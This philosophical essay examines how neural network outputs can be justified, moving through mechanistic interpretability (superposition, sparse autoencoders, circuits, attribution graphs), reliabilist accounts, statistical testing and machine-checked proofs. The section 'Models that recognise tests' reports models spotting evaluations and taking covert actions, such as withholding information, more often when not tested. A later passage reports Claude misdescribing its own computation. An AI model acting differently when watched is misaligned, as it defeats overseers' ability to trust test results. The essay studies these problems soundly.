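Unlike the bracket units, most neurons have no simple description. Chris Olah and colleagues described one in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, call this *polysemanticity* and trace it to the limited number of neurons, which forces a network to use one neuron for several features. They formally define a feature as a direction in the space of the network's activity, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly.

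The two units from the earlier example, which held p + q and p + 2q, can show how this works. Suppose the network also needs a third quantity, r, and adds it to the same units, so that they now hold

p + q + 2r and p + 2q + r.

Both units respond to all three quantities, and two numbers cannot in general determine three unknowns. But if only one quantity is usually present at a time, it can be identified from the ratio of the two values. If both values are 3, then p is 3. If the second value is double the first, the quantity is q, and if the first is double the second, it is r. The scheme fails when q and r are both 1, because both values are then also 3.

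According to the *superposition* hypothesis, networks do this on a large scale. Most things a language model can represent, such as Hebrew text or the side effects of a particular drug, are absent from any given sentence. A network can therefore store many more features than it has neurons, though the features occasionally interfere with one another. If the hypothesis is right, a single neuron, like the first of the two units, need not stand for any one feature.

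### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that researchers train to undo this packing. It rewrites the activity of a layer as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary as it goes along. For each input to the original network, it takes the list x of the layer's activities and produces an approximation

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

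- Each dᵢ is a dictionary entry, a list of numbers as long as x that gives one feature's pattern across the neurons. Researchers fix its length at 1.
- Each fᵢ says how active that feature is on this input. It is zero or positive, and the autoencoder calculates it from x with a weighted sum followed by ReLU.
- m is the number of features, usually much larger than the number of neurons.
- b is a constant list that the autoencoder also learns.

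In the standard version, training adjusts all these numbers except m to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large collection of activities:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the squared distance between the real activity and its approximation. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the features, whose weight, λ, researchers choose. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy x exactly while using hundreds of meaningless features. If the entries had no fixed length, it could reduce the penalty without changing the approximation by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ.

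In the two-unit example, with entries of length 1, the autoencoder can represent the activity (3, 3) exactly as either the entry for p at a strength of 4.24 or the entries for q and r at 2.24 each. The first term of the loss is zero in both cases. The second term is lower for p alone, because 4.24 is less than 4.47. The method therefore assumes that the explanation with less total activity is the right one, which it usually will be if features are rare.

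Rabiza describes the 2023 experiment that made the method prominent, in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to a small language model. They recorded the activity of a layer of 512 neurons on 8 billion data points and decomposed it into more than 4,000 features. Individual features responded to DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text or statements about nutrition. A person who scored features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret.

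The researchers also automated the test. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, and they measured how well a model could predict from it where the feature would be active. Features again scored higher than neurons. This is useful evidence because a vague or wrong description leads to bad predictions. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

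Even a perfect description would specify only when a feature is active. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means something inside the network and sometimes the thing in the world it corresponds to. They recommend distinguishing, as philosophers do, between a representation's *vehicle*, here a pattern of activity, and its *content*, such as Hebrew text. A pattern is a representation in their sense only if its function is to carry that content, which means the network has to use it.

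### Testing what a feature does

Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some fact off a layer's activity, such as whether a noun is plural. A successful probe shows that the layer carries this information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a thermometer attached to an engine tracks the engine's temperature even if nothing in the engine depends on the reading.

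To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers change it and watch what happens. They do this in three main ways.

- In *ablation*, they set the feature to zero or to its average value.
- In *activation patching*, they replace its value with the value it had on a different input.
- In *steering*, they raise it far above its normal level.

Suppose the pharmacist's model recommends half the dose for a patient with poor kidney function and the full dose for one whose record is otherwise identical. Researchers have found a feature that is active only on the first record. They run the model on the second record, but set that feature to the value it had on the first. If the recommendation drops to half the dose, the feature is enough to change the recommendation in this context. If they then remove the feature from the first run and the recommendation rises to the full dose, the feature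 was necessary for the lower dose there.

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers demonstrated steering with a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and images of it. When they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. This leaves little doubt that the feature affects the output, but a value so far outside the normal range is weak evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use. Patching with values that occur naturally is usually more informative.

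Features also act on one another. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as arrows between them, and define a *circuit* as the smallest part of the graph that is responsible for a task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers can ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains.

### A network that adds round a circle

The best-understood case is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It was trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, a prime. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, so the answer is 37. Hours on a clock work the same way, with 12 in place of 113. The network was a *transformer*, the kind of network used in language models, with one layer, 512 neurons and four attention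 heads, which combine information from different places in the input.

The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, without telling it how to add. After about 1,400 passes through this data, the network had in effect memorised the training pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 14,000 passes, it got the rest right too. This delay between fitting the training data and succeeding on new data is called *grokking*.

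The researchers found that the network adds by rotation. If the numbers 0 to 112 are arranged around a circle, adding b means turning b more steps. The algorithm has three stages.

1. The network converts a and b into points on circles, which it stores as the cosines and sines of the angles wa and wb. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that says how many times the numbers wind round the circle.
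2. It multiplies these values together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle w(a + b), using the identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), and the highest score wins.

The cosine is 1, its highest value, when a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer. A single circle would separate the answers badly. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, because 8 × 14 is 112, just short of the 113 that makes a full turn. The network therefore uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five count equally, then for 100 + 50 the right answer, 37, gets a total of 5. Its neighbours 36 and 38 get about −2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers,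 21 and 53, get about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues supported this account with several kinds of evidence.

| Part of the account | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as points on circles | The weights that encode a and b | Nearly all of their variation lies in a handful of the 56 possible frequencies |
| Neurons that work on products | The activity of the 512 neurons | For 433 of them, a simple formula with one frequency explains over 85 per cent of the variation |
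| Scores as sums of cosines | The network's scores for all the answers | The five-cosine formula explains about 95 per cent of the variation |
| Only these five frequencies matter | The loss after removing frequencies | Removing any of the five does serious damage, and removing all the other 51 improves performance |

The last result is the most convincing. Someone who looks for regular waves in a large table of numbers may well find some, even if the network doesn't use them. But in that case, it would be strange if removing those waves ruined the network's performance while removing the rest improved it.

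The researchers also tracked the circuit during training. The parts that use the five frequencies grew gradually while the network was still failing on new pairs. So for thousands of passes, the network's internals contained evidence of a general method that did not yet show in its answers on new pairs.

This network does much of what no network could do, according to the argument against component justification. The stored cosine for the number 10 on the circle with k = 14 should be cos(2π × 140/113), or about 0.07 of its maximum. If an engineer found 0.9 there, she would know something was wrong without checking any of the network's sums. This standard is as definite as the handbook value for a physical constant, although no designer had it in mind and it applies to a combination of weights rather than to any one of them. The identity in the second stage holds for every a and b, so it gives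 a reason to expect the right answer for the roughly 8,900 pairs not used in training.

That reason is not a guarantee, because the formula does not account for 5 per cent of the variation in the scores. In this case anyone can check the network's answers by running all 12,769 pairs, so its users do not need the circuit to justify them. The task is also unusually favourable, because mathematicians already knew the right answers and could use the theory of waves to describe the solution. Rabiza thinks that decomposing a network will generally show how its parts are connected without establishing what its overall algorithm is. Here the researchers found both, but no one has come close to doing so for a whole language model.

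### Attribution graphs in a large language model

In March 2025, Anthropic published the most detailed attempt so far to trace such paths in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing*, by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, applies it to the model.

Their basic tool is a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It reads what goes into a layer's neurons and predicts what they will pass on to that layer and later ones, whereas an autoencoder reproduces the activity it reads. The transcoder can therefore replace the neurons in the calculation. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers then follow these steps.

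1. They run the original model and record which features are active. Usually only a tiny fraction are.
2. They add corrections for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the combined system gives exactly the original output on this prompt. They also hold fixed the attention pattern, which determines which words the model draws on at each point.
3. With these things fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, words and corrections. If a feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to a later one, it contributes 1 to it.
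4. They draw the contributions as arrows, delete the unimportant ones and group features with similar meanings. The result is an *attribution graph*.
5. They test the graph by changing features in the original model.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features that favour naming a capital to raise the score for "Austin". There is also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

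A medical example is closer to the pharmacist's case. The researchers described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. The model's answer was visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that was not named in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct problem.

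A doctor can judge that intermediate step by medical standards, asking whether the woman's signs point to pre-eclampsia and whether visual disturbances are a symptom of it. Both answers are yes, and neither depends on how often the model is right. If the graph had instead led from "30 weeks" straight to a phrase common in textbooks about pregnancy, she would have had much less reason to trust the suggestion, even though the output would have been the same.

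Some of the recovered parts also perform the same function in different contexts, as components are supposed to. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer while another uses features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to get the last digit, 5. The researchers found these features were also active in texts that never mention addition, for example where a journal's volume number determines the year of publication.

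The method explains only part of the model's behaviour. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, a version that used the largest transcoder without corrections chose the same next token as the original for about half of a varied set of prompts. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples come from that quarter. Each graph also covers a single prompt, so a doctor cannot learn from the pre-eclampsia graph how the model would handle the next patient.

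These figures are compatible with large networks having meaningful parts. If researchers identify what a feature means and an intervention on it then works as predicted, that is evidence that at least one such part exists. But component justification needs a complete list of the components that affect the output, and the corrections in the second step measure what is missing from the list. Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for detecting the most serious failures of language models.

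### What a recovered component would add

A record of correct answers supports new answers to similar questions, but a recovered component can also give some support to answers to dissimilar ones. Suppose researchers have established that the pair of weights in the earlier example calculates a standard dose of 6 milligrams per kilogram, the same figure as the handbook gives. Nobody in the training data weighed more than 90 kilograms. If the rest of the network uses the result properly, there is still reason to expect the right dose for a patient who weighs 95 kilograms, because the rule does not change at 90.

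Examining the component can also show where the network will go wrong. If the handbook caps the dose at 600 milligrams and nothing in the network imposes a limit, the network will recommend too much for anyone over 100 kilograms. The pharmacist would learn this before such a patient appeared, and without a labelled test case. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* similarly argues that where errors are dangerous, people have to supplement tests with knowledge of how a network's parts work together, because there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

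Its example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem. Highlighting the part of the image that influenced the result would have identified the label, but not explained why CLIP relied on it. Inside the model, the researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict that other labels will also cause CLIP to misclassify objects, and would hesitate to use a similar model to look for weapons at an airport.

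The CLIP neurons respond to the written word "phone" because training on captioned images from the internet made that useful. They do exactly the job that training preserved them for, and are faulty only by the standard of someone who wants to know what is on the table. A recovered component can therefore be wrong in two ways. It can do its job badly, like a stored cosine of 0.9 that should be 0.07, or it can do a job that the task does not call for. The header detector in the hospitals' network would pass any test of whether it detects headers, but its fault becomes obvious once someone knows that detecting headers is what it does.

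To tell which kind of fault a component has, researchers must know fairly exactly what it represents. Williams and colleagues mention the old philosophical problem of what makes a representation mean *cats* rather than *cat-shaped things*. Suppose a feature in the pharmacist's model is active for nearly every patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and also for a few who don't take it but have had the blood test that warfarin patients need. If the feature represents warfarin, those few cases are errors and a cause for concern. If it represents the blood test, it is working correctly, and the concern is that the model treats the test as though it were the drug. The two interpretations agree on almost every record, so researchers would have to look for records on which they differ, and then find out which later parts of the network use the feature and for what.

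## Justifying outputs without knowing the components

Finding out whether a feature represents warfarin or a blood test can take a lot of work, and a large model has millions of features. People rely on many devices without knowing how their parts work. Someone who has compared a new thermometer with three old ones doesn't need to take it apart. Two positions hold that a neural network's outputs can also be justified without knowing its components. On the first, an output is justified if the system that produced it is usually right. On the second, an output is justified by checking the output itself, so it hardly matters what produced it.

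### Computational reliabilism

Goldman illustrated process reliabilism with an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, but a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. Durán and Formanek apply the idea to computer simulations, arguing that a scientist's belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one whose results are trustworthy most of the time.

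Goldman's version asks for nothing more. Durán and Formanek do, because the methods that make a simulation look reliable might themselves be faulty. For example, one well-known model of residential segregation starts by placing people at random. If the program's random-number generator doesn't produce random numbers, nobody should trust the results. So a scientist need not survey the computation, but she has to give reasons for trusting the methods by which she assessed it. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. They name four sources of reliability:

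- verification and validation
- *robustness analysis*, which looks for results that several different models share
- the history of a technique's successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself

Their example of robustness analysis is a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, and the other moved whole groups between regions. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population falling ill, because it assumed that people mix evenly. Their agreement is a reason to believe the date of the peak, but it would be a stronger reason if the simulations had not shared their starting conditions, since a mistake there would have affected both. Similarly, two neural networks trained on the same hospital records can agree because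 both learned the same error from those records.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the view to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was produced by a "reliable algorithmic system", meaning one whose outputs are true, or accurate enough for the purpose, most of the time. For a system to be reliable, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained its algorithm in accordance with what Durán calls *reliability indicators*. Durán divides these into three types in the preprint (Durán, 2025).

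- *Technical performance* covers accuracy and low error rates, and also how engineers collected the data, chose the architecture and validated the results.
- *Scientific practice* covers how far the system makes use of the concepts, theories and expertise of the field.
- *Social construction of reliability* covers debate, replication and testing by the wider community.

Durán calls the account externalist because the indicators are external to the algorithm. Suppose a program predicts that a patient has flu, and an explanation tool reports that sneezing and headache contributed most to the prediction. Someone who relies on transparency would use that report to justify the prediction, whereas Durán would look at how people built, tested and criticised the program. The account is also externalist in Goldman's sense, because it requires the system to be reliable but does not require the pharmacist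 to know that it is. Anyone who wants to show that the system is reliable must still give reasons, so Schmidt and Blatt (2026) describe computational reliabilism as a hybrid in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*.

Durán's main example of an unreliable system is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal, was 0.954. Durán takes this figure to mean that the network classified about 95 per cent of the faces correctly, which is a different quantity. He argues that the network is unreliable despite this high score, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the network connects faces with these.

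He is right to reject the network, but it is less clear that a reliabilist can reject it for this reason. If it classified new people correctly nearly every time, its outputs would satisfy the definition, however little criminology went into it. The better objection is that it probably would not be that accurate. Critics noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples wore white collars and seemed to be smiling slightly, so the network may have relied on those cues. Knowledge of the field helps us judge whether a success rate will last. Nobody had a good theory of why faces should reveal criminality, so there was reason to suspect the photographs.

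Another of Durán's cases supports this reading. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but only because hospitals gave these patients more intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have denied these patients the care that kept their risk low.

Durán says reliability is a propensity rather than a track record. A reliable system would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up. He admits he has no general account of how to weigh the indicators of reliability or what to do when they conflict. Tests at least produce a number, but it measures only part of this propensity.

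### What a test can establish

Suppose the hospitals have finished training their network. They now draw new records at random and compare its answers with those of their panel of pharmacologists. Because the network is already fixed, they can use Hoeffding's inequality without allowing for all the other networks that training might have produced. To estimate the error rate to within ε, with a probability of at most δ that the estimate is further off, they need

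n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

records. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,450. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so 18,450 records are enough for a network of any size.

A test with no failures supports a stronger conclusion from fewer cases, as it did for ordinary software. A network that failed in one case in a thousand would pass all 3,000 cases in a test only about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

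| What the tester wants to establish, with 95% confidence | Independent test cases |
|---|---|
| The error rate to within 5 percentage points | about 740 |
| The error rate to within 1 percentage point | about 18,450 |
| The error rate to within 0.1 percentage points | about 1.84 million |
| A rate below 1%, if no case fails | about 300 |
| A rate below 0.1%, if no case fails | about 3,000 |
| A rate below one in a million, if no case fails | about 3 million |

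These numbers hold only if future inputs are drawn in the same way as the test inputs and the hospitals use the test once. If they try 20 networks on the same records and keep the best, they need about 33,400 records to have the same confidence in all 20 estimates.

Even a correct error rate can mislead the pharmacist about a particular patient. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a rare liver condition, and the network is wrong about half of these patients and about 0.5 per cent of the others. Its overall error rate is then about 1 per cent, but if her patient has the condition, the more relevant rate is 50 per cent. A test of 18,450 records would include only about 185 patients with the condition, enough to estimate their error rate to within about 10 percentage points. But her patient is also a certain age, has a certain level of kidney function and takes three other medicines, and there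 may be no record that matches on all of these. Philosophers call this the *generality problem* for reliabilism, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used it to argue against Goldman. The process that produces a belief belongs to many types at once, some more reliable than others, and a reliabilist has to say which type determines whether the belief is justified.

A reliabilist can answer that the pharmacist should use the narrowest group for which she has a good estimate. This is sensible, and doctors reason the same way about drug trials. But it means that her justification gets weaker as her patient gets more unusual.

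### Why past success may not be enough

Symons and Horner worry that software can be right for an input of 40 and wrong for 41. Testers can still use random sampling to estimate how often the software is right, but the worry casts doubt on any attempt to extend that estimate to a new kind of input. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, goes further and argues that past success cannot by itself justify belief in a network's reliability, though he thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks.

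He points out that the general record of deep learning is of little use as evidence, because nobody knows how many failed networks researchers have thrown away. The record of one particular network is better evidence, but he sees two problems with it. First, training often produces several networks that do equally well on the test and then behave very differently in practice, which researchers call *underspecification*. Second, in many fields, many kinds of event are individually rare but common as a group, so a test may include a good number of these events and still miss most kinds.

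The second problem is real, but Duede seems to draw too strong a conclusion from it. Suppose there are 10,000 rare combinations of medicines, and each occurs once in 100,000 patients. Together they make up a tenth of all patients. A test of 18,450 records would miss more than 8,000 of the combinations. The estimated error rate would still be correct to within a percentage point, because Hoeffding's inequality holds however the rare cases are distributed. But the test would not show how the network does on each missed combination, or how much harm its mistakes there would cause. Underspecification is more serious because it concerns what happens when the patients change, and a random sample of the old patients won't help with that.

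Duede next asks whether we could rely on a network as we rely on a scientific instrument, and he distinguishes two kinds. A Geiger counter is *physically mediated*. Radiation passing through the gas inside it frees an electron, which frees more, until there is a charge large enough to measure. People can rely on the counter once they know the conditions in which it works, even if they don't understand the physics. Galileo, for example, improved his telescopes before anyone could properly explain refraction. A simulation is *theoretically mediated*: we trust it because it carries out a procedure whose principles someone can state and defend. Duede thinks a network is neither, because no physical process runs from the medicines in a patient's body to the network's recommendation, and nobody can state the principles that its procedure carries out.

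Duede also argues that relying on a network is unlike relying on a human expert. A physicist may accept a theorem whose proof she cannot follow, because a respected mathematician proved it and referees approved the proof. This is acceptable only because somebody has examined the proof. Even if a network has something like reasons, nobody can examine them, so trust in its outputs cannot be traced back to someone who has checked those reasons. Duede concludes that justified reliance on networks belongs to a new category. He expects the justification to come from methods of experimenting on networks, though he considers these methods immature.

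*Of opaque oracles* replies to a related argument by Inkeri Koskinen, who holds that science requires researchers to trust one another and that an opaque network leaves them with nobody to trust, because nobody understands everything it has learned. The paper offers AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample. Scientists can rely on it if trustworthy researchers have properly carried out tests that compellingly establish its reliability for the context. In 2020, for instance, the organisers of a contest tested AlphaFold2 on protein structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. Scientists who rely on such tests are trusting people who have examined evidence about the predictions, though not about what the network based them on.

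This answers Duede for proteins like those in the tests, but his comparison with instruments still matters for other cases. Someone who takes a Geiger counter up a mountain for the first time can expect it to work because she has reason to think the same physics applies there. A network's record provides no comparable reason to trust its outputs for an unfamiliar kind of protein or patient, though a recovered component might.

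### Knowing how a device fails

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three problems for the view. The first concerns how warrants are passed on, which he and Symons had already disputed with Barberousse and Vorms. The second is that an artifact's reliability depends on its internal features, which an account based on external indicators cannot ignore. The third is what he calls error-related opacity. It matters a great deal to users whether they can find out the source and nature of a device's errors.

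Suppose two networks are each wrong about 1 per cent of patients. The first makes all its mistakes on the 2 per cent of records that lack a recent kidney test, and gets half of those wrong. The second network's mistakes follow no pattern that anyone can see. A pharmacist who knows how the first network fails can work out those 2 per cent by hand and rely on the network for the rest. With the second, she would have to check every recommendation, which makes it much less useful to her even though its error rate is the same.

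A reliabilist can reply that nobody has to inspect the first network's components to discover this. In a test of 18,450 records, the network would make about 185 mistakes, and a tester who sorted them would soon notice that the records involved all lacked a kidney test. This reply works for failures that occur in the test and follow a pattern people can describe, but not for failures that the test cannot produce. If the earlier network with no limit on the dose had been tested only on patients under 100 kilograms, the missing limit would have caused no mistakes.

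Schmidt and Blatt, taking up Alvarado's point, accept that full transparency is often too much to ask, but think that some information about a system's inner workings is indispensable for anticipating its errors. They want developers to supply a "construction model" that describes the system's main elements, how these interact, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. For a neural network, such a document could describe the data, architecture and training procedure, but it could not describe what the trained weights do unless interpretability researchers had found out.

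### People, stakes and certifiers

Schmidt and Blatt also argue, against Durán and Formanek, that reliability belongs to a program's output and a person's interpretation of it combined, because beliefs come from both. Their example is a rescue robot under development in the German project KIARA, which would explore places such as a suspected bomb laboratory and map the radiation. The robot's screen may show the label "door, 100%". A newcomer might take this as certain, while one of the robot's developers would know how often such labels are wrong. The radiation map is designed for solid sources, and an operator who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude that a room with contaminated air is safe.

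A pharmacist's error rate can also differ from that of the network she uses. Suppose a network makes 1,000 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. A pharmacist who accepts them all ends up with ten false beliefs. An experienced colleague spots eight of the ten mistakes but wrongly rejects five good recommendations, so she has seven false beliefs. A third pharmacist spots the same eight mistakes but distrusts computers and rejects 50 good recommendations, so he has 52. The network's error rate is 1 per cent in every case, but the pharmacists' rates are 1, 0.7 and 5.2 per cent.

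Schmidt and Blatt argue that how low the rate has to be depends on what is at stake. They rely on *pragmatic encroachment*, the disputed idea that a belief's practical importance affects whether it amounts to knowledge. For example, remembering that your bank opens on Saturdays may be enough for you to know it if missing a deposit would only mean a small fine. If missing the deposit would be disastrous, it seems that you don't know until you have checked. Epistemologists who reject this idea can still accept that the required rate depends on the stakes, because a pharmacist needs better evidence to act on a dose than to accept a suggestion about the label's wording.

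Another objection, from Humphreys, is that we should stop considering an algorithm reliable if it occasionally produces an absurd result, even if this happens too rarely to affect its error rate. Durán has defended reliabilism against him. Testing separately for each kind of mistake could accommodate Humphreys's point. A network that sometimes recommends a hundred times the right dose might pass a test that allows a 1 per cent error rate, but fail one that requires fewer than one such overdose in a million recommendations. The second test takes about three million cases, which is more than anyone has for most medical purposes.

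Most users can't do any of this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to assess the system and its trained users together, following recognised standards. Internalists can then say that the pharmacist may rely on reasons other people hold if she has a reason to trust the certifier. Schmidt and Blatt think she usually will have one in a country where critics are free to expose bad certifiers. Even with such a reason, her belief will be only as good as the certifier's tests.

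### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a thermometer, a recent language model can behave differently when its input looks like a test, which makes it harder to test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing and 0.92 for the human baseline. The models tested date from the first half of 2025, so these results may well understate what current models can do.

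Models' ability to recognize tests can be harmful because it affects how they behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as withholding information the user needed, when they treated the situation as a test than when they did not.

Suppose a model makes no mistakes on inputs it classifies as tests and is wrong 5 per cent of the time on all others. If it correctly classifies 90 per cent of test cases and mistakes 10 per cent of real cases for tests, its error rate will be 0.5 per cent in the test and 4.5 per cent in use. More test cases would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure. The mathematics requires test inputs to be drawn in the same way as real ones, and inputs that the model can tell apart from real ones do not meet this condition.

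The best remedy is to use unaltered cases from real use. The hospitals could run ordinary records through their ordinary software and have the panel review a random sample of the recommendations afterwards. Nothing in the input would then mark it as a test. This is much harder for situations that testers cannot let happen, such as a model having a real opportunity to sabotage a hospital's computers.

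Another remedy is to examine the network's internals. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns connected with recognising tests and found that the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Here interpretability research helps establish whether a test result can be trusted. Someone who prefers testing because it avoids questions about a network's components may therefore still have to answer a few.

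### Checking the output itself

Sometimes nobody needs an error rate to justify an output. If a program reports that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers and see that the answer is right, even if the program guessed.

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies this thought to science. He uses an old distinction between the *context of discovery*, in which scientists come up with ideas, and the *context of justification*, in which they support them. He argues that a network's opacity does no harm in discovery, as long as scientists justify the resulting claim by other means.

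His first case comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot both by its geometry and by algebraic quantities such as its *signature*, and had suspected that the two were related. Alex Davies and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, so there was probably a connection. They found that three of the geometric quantities influenced its predictions most, and used them to formulate a conjecture. After finding counterexamples, they revised the conjecture and proved the new version. The proof does not involve the network, so the theorem is equally secure however the conjecture was found.

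Duede's other case concerns the locations of aftershocks. The best available theory predicted them with an AUC of 0.583 and a network reached 0.85, which suggested that the theory was missing something. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress in the rock accounted for almost all of the predictions' variation. Duede's claim that the improved theory stands without the network has some unexpected support from *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo, 2019), which showed that a formula with two adjustable parameters predicts the locations as well as the network does.

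Duede limits his argument, saying that opacity still matters when people treat a network's output as a finding in its own right or base a high-stakes decision on it. His example of such a finding is a prediction of protein structure, so he disagrees with *Of opaque oracles* about whether AlphaFold2's record is enough to justify its outputs. The pharmacist's case is an example of a high-stakes decision.

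### Proofs that a machine has checked

OpenAI has provided a large-scale example of checkable outputs. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, as it reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every inference. A small program called the *kernel* checks each proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules of logic.

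When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem has the same support whether the proof came from a mathematician, a neural network or a random sequence of symbols. Nobody has to know how reliable the model is, because the kernel would reject the bad proofs even if there were a thousand for every good one. Some manuscripts have no kernel-checked proof, and *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that their results may contain errors. Readers of these manuscripts have to check the argument themselves, wait for other mathematicians to do so, or rely on the model's record.

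Machine-checked proofs also rely on component justification, but of the proof checker rather than the network. A proof may have more steps than anyone could survey. We trust the result because people have examined the checker's kernel, which applies the same few rules at each step, and because a chain of valid inferences is itself valid. The kernel is a component with a specification, and the composition rule comes from logic. The four conditions for justifying a simulation through its components are easier to meet here than they were for the cooling body, because there is no approximation error to bound.

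The statement of the theorem is the one component that still needs human judgement. The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes what someone wrote in Lean, but not that they wrote what they meant. For example, when subtracting one natural number from another would give a negative number, Lean gives 0 instead, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that contains such a subtraction may be correct in Lean but differ from the one its author had in mind. Mathematicians therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, though they can skip the proof.

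### Written reasoning

Most claims have no formal proof, but language models can write out arguments for them. Suppose the pharmacist's model supports its recommendation with three claims: the kidneys remove most of this drug from the body, the patient's kidneys work at about a third of the normal rate, and the manufacturer advises half the dose for such patients. No handbook covers the combination of four medicines, but the pharmacist can look up the first and third claims and find the second in the patient's record. If all three are correct, she has a reason to halve the dose.

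This reason does not depend on the text accurately describing what the network did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two separate paths to add 36 and 59. When they asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools (add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry the 1). That description of the computation was false, but it is a sound argument that 36 + 59 = 95, and anyone who follows it is justified in believing the answer. Similarly, a published proof may bear little resemblance to how its author found it.

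Written reasoning therefore weakens Duede's objection to treating networks as experts. He argued in 2022 that people cannot evaluate a network's reasons, if it has any. A model that writes out an argument gives reasons that people can evaluate, whether or not those reasons led to its answer.

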